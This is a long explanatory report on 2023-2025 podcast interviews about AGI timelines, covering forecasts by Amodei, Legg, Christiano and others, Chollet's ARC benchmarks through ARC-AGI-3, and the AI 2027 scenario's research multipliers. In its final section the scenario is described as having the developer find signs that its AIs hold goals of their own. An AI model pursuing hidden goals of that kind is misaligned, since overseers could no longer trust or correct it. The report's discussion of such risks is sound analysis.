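# Long-form podcast interviews on AGI timelines, 2023 to 2025

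## The interviews, the guests and what each was forecasting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of things people can do. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and even more about when it will arrive. Between 2023 and 2025, much of that debate took place in long recorded interviews, most of them on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where the same host questioned people who expected AGI within a few years and people who expected it in twenty. The guests mostly discussed large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and whether bigger and better-trained versions would be enough to reach AGI.

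The host, Dwarkesh Patel, studied software engineering at college. He talks to one or two guests at a time, usually for between an hour and a half and three hours, though his interview with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind lasted 44 minutes and the one with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, lasted four and a half hours. Patel publishes a transcript of each interview and leaves comments open. The transcripts vary in quality. Aschenbrenner's had an editor, while the one for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the unedited output of software that once transcribed "Dyson sphere" as "decimal sphere".

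The guests rarely debated each other, but Patel carried their arguments from one interview to the next. In October 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he told Christiano what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had forecast on the show that August, and asked why Christiano expected a longer wait. He described the forecast fairly but added his own inference that something superhuman could hardly come long after the threshold Amodei had named. Amodei had been vaguer, saying that things got "a little murky" past that point. In April 2025, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel asked Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not connected two facts into a discovery. He had first put this question to Amodei. Alexander and Kokotajlo had just published a scenario called *AI 2027*.

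Patel usually argued against his guests' views. He wrote that he "came in skeptical" to the *AI 2027* interview, and he told the two guests that he had changed his mind about their central claim three or four times while preparing. Later that month he interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought AGI was decades off, and countered with the recent speed of progress.

In the notes to that interview, Patel disclosed that he is an angel investor in Mechanize, the startup that Erdil and Besiroglu founded to automate all work after leaving Epoch AI, a research group where they had worked on AI forecasts. It is not obvious how the investment would affect his view of AGI timelines, since Mechanize profits if AI can do jobs, while its founders say that doing all of them will take decades. The investment is a better reason for caution when he relies on the company's arguments, as he did that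 June in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where he quoted a Mechanize post on the shortage of training data for AI that operates a computer. His friendships with guests are another reason for caution. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner — 2027 AGI, China/US super-intelligence race, & the return of history*, he introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend and said that many of his questions came out of dinners with Aschenbrenner, Sholto Douglas (another guest) and a couple of others.

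### How the models learn

Much of the argument depends on two stages of training. In **pretraining**, a model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next word. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei explained to Patel why this is harder than it sounds. A model has to know the answer to continue "two plus two equals", and it has to work out what Mary believes to continue a story in which she puts an object in a room and Chuck takes it away unseen. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and model size. Amodei said that they can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures.

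A model's abilities are much harder to forecast than its loss. Amodei said nobody could tell from the loss when a model would learn arithmetic, and compared the problem to predicting the weather on a particular day when only the averages are predictable. Christiano made the same point against confident timelines. He agreed that a bigger model would be smarter, but he knew of no curve relating the falling loss to useful mental work, so he could not say how big would be enough. Forecasters can therefore accept the same trend lines and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

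In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts a task, the training process scores the attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Aschenbrenner likened pretraining to a lecture in which the words fly past, and reinforcement learning to working at a practice problem, failing, and finally finding a solution that makes sense to you. Amodei pointed out in 2023 that someone has to design the measure of success for reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining the text already contains the next word. Mathematics with known answers and code that must pass tests are easy to score, but most office work is not, and guests in 2025 disagreed about how much that would limit the method.

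Guests measure scale in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude more computing power means a hundred times as much.

### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei when something "kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei answered that in two or three years, so in 2025 or 2026, a model might seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked with it for an hour. The main reason he gave that this might not happen was that companies or governments might slow development for safety. He also said that this might not be the point at which models take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He suspected that these thresholds would fall within a few years of each other, but he gave no dates for the later ones.

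Legg gave a proper **timeline median**, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, he told Patel he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, although he had claimed only even odds, not that AGI would arrive in 2028. Patel read him a 2011 blog post in which Legg had given a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. The median of that distribution is about 2027, so Legg's median had moved by about a year in twelve years. He had reached his view around 2001, reasoning that computing power and data would both grow exponentially and that during the 2020s developers could train models on more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

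Christiano was forecasting a much more demanding event. Patel asked him when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy. Christiano said 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, adding that the figures were six or nine months old. He then worked through an estimate aloud, giving about a 50% chance that a model with some five orders of magnitude more effective training computation than GPT-4 would be as capable as people in the ways that matter, and about 50% again that it would slot into jobs without much further work. Within ten minutes, after Patel pushed on the arithmetic, Christiano allowed that these guesses would suggest something like 60% by 2040, which would move his median from after 2040 to before it. He said he did not know which figure he would endorse on reflection. He called all the numbers "pretty made up", and they are better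 read as a rough statement of wide uncertainty than as a date.

Aschenbrenner, who was launching an investment firm built around AGI, released a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* on the day of his interview in June 2024. He expected models smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and as smart as the smartest experts by 2027 or 2028. He based these forecasts on extending past trends. In the abstract for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a talk he gave that September, he counted half an order of magnitude a year from larger training runs and another half from more efficient algorithms. Together, these would multiply effective computing power by 10,000 in four years. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which also took four years, to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size.

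The trend alone does not produce an AI worker, so Aschenbrenner added "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a capable model from being useful, for example by letting it use a computer or think for longer before it answers. This part of his case is less certain. When Patel asked how long it would take to get models to think productively for much longer, he said somewhere between six months and three years.

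### The episodes and their forecasts

The table lists the four interviews above and the six that followed, in order. The forecasts by Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken are given as reported in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, forecast a date that appears in the title of his episode in Patel's listing.

| Date | Guests | Length | Date forecast | Event forecast |
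|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2023 | Dario Amodei | 1 h 59 min | Two or three years | A model that seems like a generally well-educated human over an hour's talk |
| 26 October 2023 | Shane Legg | 44 min | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do |
| 31 October 2023 | Paul Christiano | 3 h 7 min | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere |
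| 4 June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 4 h 31 min | 2027–2028 | Models as smart as the smartest experts, almost a drop-in remote worker |
| 11 June 2024 | François Chollet, Mike Knoop | 1 h 34 min | Chollet doubted it would happen within a year | An LLM scoring 80% on Chollet's ARC puzzles |
| April 2025 | Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 2½ h | 2027, with superintelligence possible in 2028 | AGI, reached by first automating the coding in AI research |
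| April 2025 | Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu | About 3 h | Erdil around 2045, Besiroglu about five years sooner | AI that can do literally everything people do remotely |
| May 2025 | Sholto Douglas, Trenton Bricken | – | End of 2026; within five years | Reliable computer-using agents; automation of white-collar tasks |
| September 2025 | Richard Sutton | – | – | Argued that language models are a dead end |
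| 17 October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | 2 h 25 min | About a decade | An agent one would hire like an intern |

The headings are a poor guide to what guests said. In his notes, Patel gives both Mechanize founders "2045+ timelines", although Besiroglu gave an earlier date than Erdil. The heading on that part of the transcript refers to a wait of three decades, when 2045 was two decades away.

### What each guest counted as AGI

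Legg would want a system to reach human level on a wide suite of tests, and then he would invite people to look for any mental task that humans typically manage and the system fails. If they searched hard and found none, he would call it AGI. Chollet, the Google researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, told Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that general intelligence is the ability to take on any new problem and master it quickly from very little data. He rejected breadth of skill as the measure, so a system could do every existing job after training on each one and still not qualify.

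Other guests forecast when AI could do people's jobs. Aschenbrenner and Erdil both discussed a **drop-in remote worker**, an AI that a firm could take on in place of someone who works at a computer. Their dates are about seventeen years apart. Some of that gap comes from wording, because Aschenbrenner said "almost" and Erdil said "literally everything", and the last few per cent of any job may take longest. But wording seems unlikely to explain most of it, since Erdil's stated reason was that jobs need many more abilities than optimists suppose.

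Alexander and Kokotajlo cared less about whether AI could do every job. The first milestone in their scenario is narrower: the **superhuman coder**, an AI that does the coding part of AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. Alexander explained that they focus on coding because they think automating it would speed up AI research, which would then overcome AI's remaining limitations. A sceptic could accept that the superhuman coder will arrive in 2027 and still deny that the later advances would follow soon.

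Amodei and Karpathy used the word "intern" to mean different things. In August 2023 Amodei, describing the quality of Claude's answers, said that it already felt like an intern in most areas, though he warned that a chatbot answering single questions was hard to compare with an employee. Two years later Karpathy used the word for an agent that one would actually hire and could leave to work on its own, which he thought was about a decade off.

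Forecasters sometimes disagree less once they name the specific event they are forecasting. In his June 2025 essay, Patel set aside the word AGI and gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a human by 2032. An *AI 2027* co-author replied in the comments that the tax task corresponded roughly to the superhuman coder, which he then expected in early 2028. Their dates for that event were less than a year apart. They still disagreed about learning on the job, for which the co-author's even-odds date was the end of 2028.

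METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a way to measure progress without settling on a definition. Its **time horizon** is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour, not that it can work for only an hour. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025 that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and that by 2030 the curve could reach tasks of a month or a year. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to a working month of about 167 hours in a little over four years, which is consistent with the lower end of his range. Patel said that the measurements covered only "certain kinds of tasks". He added that reasoning had turned out simpler than he expected, and that agency might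 too. Erdil addressed only that comparison, not the curve. He said there had been reason to expect reasoning to come more easily, because many of AI's early milestones, including chess, were already feats of complex reasoning.

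## François Chollet on whether language models memorise or reason (June 2024)

A week after Aschenbrenner's interview, Patel spoke to François Chollet, who thought that the models on Aschenbrenner's trend line were not becoming any more intelligent. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles and created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. He considered neural networks useful, and told Patel that bigger models would keep bringing benefits but would not lead to AGI.

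Chollet's argument starts from the difference between skill, which is how well a system does a particular task, and intelligence, which he defines as the ability to master a new task quickly. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human and still have very little intelligence by this definition, since it might need millions more games to learn anything else. Chollet said people need intelligence because the world keeps changing. Many insects manage with behaviour that evolution has fixed in their genes, and he thought evolution would have done the same for humans if their lives were predictable enough.

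### A puzzle that nobody can study for

In 2019 Chollet released a set of puzzles to test intelligence in this sense, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2024*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A rule unique to that puzzle turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and two attempts to produce its partner.

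Here is a simple puzzle of the same kind, invented for illustration. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with a two-cell grey shape on the left and a four-cell grey shape on the right. The output has only the four-cell shape, now red. The second input has three grey shapes, and the biggest, with five cells, is on the left. The output again has only the biggest shape, in red. The test input has shapes of two, six and four cells, so the answer is a black grid with the six-cell shape in the same place, coloured red. The solver has to guess a rule (keep the biggest shape and paint it red), check it against both pairs, and discard rivals such as "keep the shape on the right", which fits the first pair but not the second.

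The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, which children have by about the age of four. He said that average people score about 85%. Patel doubted that the online workers who produced this figure were typical, and later evidence does not quite settle the question. Chollet and colleagues cite a New York University study in which, for 99% of the public evaluation puzzles, at least one worker out of ten found the solution. This shows that almost every puzzle is solvable, but it does not give an average score.

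Patel also suggested that models failed because they received the grids as strings of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet replied that a model could handle the format after some training on particular puzzles, as long as the test puzzles were small variations on them. He said it failed when a puzzle used an unfamiliar rule.

### The store of small programs

Chollet described an LLM as a large memory full of small programs, meaning methods for answering particular kinds of question. A prompt leads the model to a stored program, and the model applies it to the new inputs. Training a bigger model on more text adds to the store, so the model can do more tasks, but Chollet held that it gets no better at working out a method it does not already have.

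Patel read Chollet a question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics on which models scored about 95%. The question gave the fractions of a class of 30 who were 11, 12 and 13 years old and asked how many students were another age. Chollet said that a model could recall the template for such questions and fill in the numbers. He accepted that this was reasoning in one sense, but the sense he cared about was assembling a new method from pieces of old ones when the solver has no template.

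Chollet's best example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could solve shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but would fail at nine. A model that had learned the general method would handle every shift equally well. He cited no experiment for this, so it is better taken as an illustration than as proof.

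### Patel's objections

Patel's main objection was that larger models do better. GPT-2 could not do school mathematics and GPT-4 could, so the models seemed to be moving towards more general reasoning. Chollet replied that GPT-4 had more skills but generalised to the same degree. Patel argued that a model can store one program for many skills more efficiently than one for each, so he expected growing models to find methods that work across more skills. Chollet agreed that LLMs generalise somewhat. He said their fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what they have learned) forces them to compress, and that they build new programs from pieces of old ones. He thought there was a ceiling, because such a neural network is a smooth curve fitted to the training data and can only handle cases near that data.

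Patel's hardest example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers once its prompt included a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet said he assumed it had found a suitable template in its vast training data. This reply is weak because it could be given for any success and outsiders could hardly check it. His argument from ARC was stronger. If models learned new things so efficiently, its puzzles should have been easy for them, but in June 2024 they were not.

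Patel also argued that people depend on practice. Children drill algebra for years, he said, yet nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely memorised algebra. Chollet agreed in part, saying that school is mostly memorisation and that nobody can reason without a stock of knowledge. "We have a memory, but we are not a memory," he told Patel, meaning that people can also cope when they remember nothing that applies. By this point the two agreed that people mix recall with reasoning, but they disagreed about how much reasoning ability the models had.

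The most important objection for timelines was that most jobs may not need novelty. Patel asked when an employer would realise that a programmer was really an LLM. Chollet said probably on the first day, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. Patel then asked him to imagine a model trained on recordings of every remote worker's screen. Chollet conceded that memorisation could automate almost anything as long as the work did not change, and that this might cover a lot of jobs. He could therefore accept much of Aschenbrenner's forecast about work and still deny that the result would be AGI.

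The last objection was that fine-tuned models were already making progress on ARC. Jack Cole, who led a team competing on the benchmark, had reached about 35% with a model roughly a thousand times smaller than the leading ones. Chollet answered that Cole had trained the model on millions of generated ARC-style puzzles, whereas a five-year-old does well on first sight. He also said that the gains came from test-time fine-tuning, in which the team adjusts the model on the examples in each test puzzle, and that the score fell to 1% or 2% without it. Chollet saw this as support for his view, because the model was now changing in response to a new task. Each change applied only to that puzzle. In 2025, Patel took up the separate problem of lasting learning on the job.

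Patel and Chollet's disagreement had narrowed by this point. Patel said his friends who expected AGI soon also thought that scale was not enough. They expected developers to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and they thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet thought it would be hard, unlike enlarging a model's memory, which he considered easy. He said the question was an empirical one.

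### Program search and the prize

Chollet proposed combining deep learning with program search. Deep learning adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, which uses computing power efficiently but requires many examples. Program search tries combinations of basic operations, such as "find the biggest shape" and "paint it red", until one turns every example input into the right output. It can find a rule from two or three examples, but the number of combinations grows very rapidly as programs get longer, even with the 100 to 200 operations used by the ARC solvers of the time. Chollet wanted a search to do the reasoning while a neural network suggested promising next steps and judged when to turn back, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick the few moves worth calculating.

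*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) provides some experimental support for this. In its controlled test, a neural network guiding a program search did best at reusing what it had learned on new ARC-like tasks, and it did significantly worse without the search.

Mike Knoop, co-founder of the automation company Zapier, joined the later part of the interview. He had assumed that LLMs would have nearly solved ARC, as they had other benchmarks, and was shocked to find that scores had barely moved in four years and that few people in AI had heard of ARC. He also worried that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Chollet said that OpenAI had set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years, by being secretive and by drawing nearly everyone into work on LLMs.

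Chollet and Knoop therefore offered a little over $1 million in prizes, including $500,000 for the first team to score 85%. Winners had to publish their solutions. Entries had to run offline within 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, which ruled out GPT-4 and other commercial models. Knoop expected the benchmark to last for years.

Chollet doubted that an LLM would score 80% on the test within a year, but said that if one did so without training on material that anticipated the test, LLMs were "quite possibly" on the path to AGI. He had no objection to a model writing and running code, but he considered it cheating to generate millions of practice puzzles, because some would inevitably resemble the hidden ones.

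### From GPT-4o to o3 on the first benchmark

Within days of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the route Chollet had approved. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and got the model to debug the most promising failures. He took his answers from the programs that best fitted the examples. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize's organisers verified his scores of 42% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 43% on a "semi-private" set of 100, which they keep unpublished but send to commercial models for testing. GPT-4o got 9% and 5% when asked for the answers directly.

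Greenblatt did not test on the private set that decides the prize. The sets also differ in difficulty. A 2020 entry that used blind search and no neural network scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. According to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1*, this is also why claims of over 50% on the public set with GPT-4o did not count as official scores.

Both sides could cite the result. GPT-4o evidently contained the pieces of many solutions, as Patel's friends believed, but a program outside the model did the searching and checking, roughly as Chollet had proposed. The 43% score was also less impressive than it looked, because the blind-search entries of 2020 had together solved 49% of the private set, a sign that many of the puzzles were too easy to solve by brute force. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs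 per puzzle to reach 85%.

When the 2024 contest closed in November, Cole's team had the highest score, 55.5%. OpenAI had meanwhile released o1-preview, trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It scored only 18% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described o1's approach as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and still called for new ideas.

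Three months later, on 20 December 2024, Chollet announced in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize later estimated that the runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, a few hundred puzzles rather than the millions Chollet had objected to. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

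### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a puzzle took people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. Scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 between the two benchmarks across all the approaches covered in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 offline contest scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Two program-search entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 26.0% and 29.4% in September, at far greater cost. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2%, at $15.72 a puzzle.

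The ARC Prize Foundation came to distrust some of these gains. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper that names Chollet as the benchmark's designer, the foundation said it believed leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on a dense sample of ARC-like puzzles. Its evidence included a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own number-to-colour code, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that ARC data was common in the training material, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from that data.

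ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. Each level is scored on efficiency, by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25% for the level and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but it accepted a game once two of its ten testers had finished it, so a typical person might not finish every one.

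The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores depend a lot on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University researchers, who had worked with a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that people had put their own understanding of particular games into the harness, and kept such results off its official leaderboard.

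OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies a different problem, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and condensed long histories. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning.

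ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning setting was "none".

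The Standard figure is fairer for comparing models. But the adapter, as defined, contains no hints about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. Even the lower figure is a very large gain on 0.50% in under six months. ARC Prize made all of these measurements itself. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that other teams publish scores on the easier public games without any standard verification. Those scores should be listed separately.

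### Whether Chollet was wrong

On one reading of these results, Chollet was wrong about language models. He doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, and o3 passed that mark in a little over six months, though only with the larger budget. He had called deliberate reasoning the hard part. OpenAI, which he had blamed for holding AGI back, got such reasoning working on his benchmark, apparently by much the same recipe that Patel's friends had described.

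On the other reading, o3 was the change he had asked for. He had criticised models that learn in pretraining and then stay frozen, and there the evidence favours him. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation wrote in 2026 that the latest models still did poorly on it without extended reasoning. Chollet took this view himself in December 2024, writing that o3 fixed the basic limitation of LLMs, that it was a form of program search guided by deep learning, and that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same result from GPT-4.

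He was partly guessing, however. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and Chollet only supposed that it searched through many chains of reasoning while another model judged them. He noted two differences from his own proposal. The "programs" were passages of English, which a computer cannot run and check as it can code. And the system relied on reasoning that human experts had written and labelled, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero had learned from its own play. (Learning from experience became the centre of Richard Sutton's separate case against language models in 2025.)

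Chollet seems to have been right about what pretraining alone could do, but to have overestimated how far off the missing part was. The second point matters more for forecasting AGI. He had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI, but the reasoning models he praised six months later were built on them.

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that ARC had flaws and that a successor was coming, and work on ARC-AGI-2 had been under way since 2022. The criticism that he produces a new test whenever a model passes the old one is therefore not quite fair. But his criterion for AGI does shift by design. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

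His view of the models has changed considerably. In 2024 he told Patel that GPT-4 generalised no better than its predecessors. The 2026 paper says reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle new problems, and predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It also says that these models can reason only in fields where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked during training, and that highly efficient adaptation remains "well outside our reach".

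Five months after the foundation wrote that, Astra outplayed the median tester on nearly every level of the benchmark meant to measure such adaptation. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a "step change", but the organisation maintained that it did not prove AGI because closed, predictable games lack the real world's open-endedness. Neither Chollet's December 2024 post nor the 2026 paper gives a date for AGI.

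## The AI 2027 authors on AGI by 2027 (April 2025)

Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, unlike Chollet, dated nearly every step towards AGI. In April 2025 they published a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes its human developers during 2027, and Patel released his interview with them the same day.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast in August 2021, covering the next five years. It contained plenty of mistakes, but he foresaw models that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He told Patel that he had meant to continue the story to AGI, but deleted the chapter on 2027 because AI in the story was starting to automate its own development by then, and he was too unsure of what would follow.

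Kokotajlo wrote the sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others, and Alexander turned their draft into a story. The team reports that it ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. Alexander said he trusted Kokotajlo partly because he had risked millions of dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. That refusal is good evidence that Kokotajlo believes his forecast, but not that the forecast is right.

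### The story and its first predictions

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to speed up AI research. Its agents are useful but unreliable in 2025. Better agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. It still lacks **research taste**, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, but it writes code so fast that the company can quickly build training tasks to teach the missing skills. AI can do the whole research process by August, and by December it is much better than the best humans at every mental task. Forecasters call this runaway improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, an **intelligence explosion**. The story splits in mid-2027, when the company finds inconclusive signs that its AIs have goals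 of their own. In one ending it goes back to an earlier model, and in the other it patches the problem and carries on.

The forecasts for 2025 were modest. When Patel asked how well AI would operate a computer by the end of the year, Kokotajlo guessed that "they won't be making basic mouse click errors" but "still won't be able to autonomously operate for long periods on their own". For Patel's example of a half-hour job, organising an office happy hour, Kokotajlo expected "something that can kind of do that, but unreliably". He said that if you let it run your life, "it would make some hilarious mistakes that would appear on Twitter and ...". But he thought that "the MVP of it will probably exist by this year", meaning a first version that more or less works.

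### How the multipliers work

The authors measure how much AI speeds up research with an **R&D progress multiplier**, the number of months of ordinary progress made in one month with AI's help. It covers only progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability. Kokotajlo guessed 5x for the superhuman coder and 25x for the **superhuman AI researcher**, which can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and in many copies. For a superintelligent researcher he said "something in the hundreds or maybe like 1000x".

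The effect on overall AI progress is smaller, because computing power keeps growing at its usual speed. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms and computing power each add half an order of magnitude a year. On that assumption, a 5x multiplier on algorithmic progress triples overall progress, from 1 order of magnitude a year to 3 (2.5 from algorithms and 0.5 from computing power). Kokotajlo's figure was 2.5x. He seems to have halved the 5 and left out the contribution of computing power, which makes little difference at higher multipliers (13x against 12.5x when algorithms improve 25 times faster). He gave the figure when Patel asked how soon AI would have reached its 2025 level if superhuman coders had existed in 2017. At 2.5x, those eight years of progress would have taken a little over three.

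Patel found that plausible, but asked how a 5x speedup could become 1,000x within about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the written model behind the scenario, explains the increase. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of computing power, then shortens that time according to the multiplier.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, humans only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
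|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4 years (15% chance of none) | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000x | – | – |

A constant 25x multiplier would cut the 19 years in the second row to about nine months. But the multiplier rises towards 250x along the way, and if it climbs smoothly, the 19 years shrink to under four months. Alexander told Patel to think of the forecast as a timeline of 2070 or 2100 in which the last 50 to 70 years all happen in 2027 and 2028.

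The ranges around these medians are very wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the step with a 19-year median. Assuming the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for full superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

The multipliers are structured guesses. For the superhuman coder, the authors assumed that programming would become about 100 times faster while experiments still took time to run. They then multiplied several smaller gains, such as concentrating chips on one project at a time and catching bugs before an experiment starts, to get 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x.

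They began the 25x estimate with researchers who work 30 times faster but share the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Informal polls of researchers led them to estimate that this would cut each hour's output to 22% of normal, for a net speedup of roughly 7x (30 times 22%). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots. This gave 26x. A survey of five people from leading AI companies gave 24x after some adjustment. Their first attempt, a list of separate speedups like the one for coding, had given 417x, and they set it aside because it felt too high.

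The two methods that agree are not fully independent, since both include the same 2.5x adjustment. The team has also become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts that milestone three to five years later. Whether scarce computing power would lower the multiplier further is a separate dispute.

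### Is "nothing happens" the safe forecast?

Patel said optimists had been wrong before. After ChatGPT came out, friends of his who knew the field thought coding agents were nearly solved, but each stage since had proved harder than they expected. Alexander replied that forecasters as a group had underestimated the pace of progress. He recalled that in surveys of AI experts by the researcher Katja Grace, respondents had put some achievements five or ten years away, but AI managed them within about six months. He also said the forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, had moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 and then to 2030.

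The surveys are the better evidence because events proved the experts wrong, although Alexander was unsure of the year. The Metaculus figures show only that forecasters changed their minds, since AGI had not arrived and nobody could yet say whether a forecast of 2050 was too late. Kokotajlo cited the economist Robin Hanson's bet against large AI revenues as another example of pessimism, but admitted that plenty of people more bullish than he was had already been wrong.

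Patel then asked why he shouldn't start from a 0.01% chance of an intelligence explosion and demand extremely strong evidence before treating it as the most likely outcome. Alexander said there was no neutral starting point. He argued that people treat "nothing ever happens" as the default, but that AI had been improving steadily for years, so anyone who predicts that nothing will happen has to explain why the improvement would stop.

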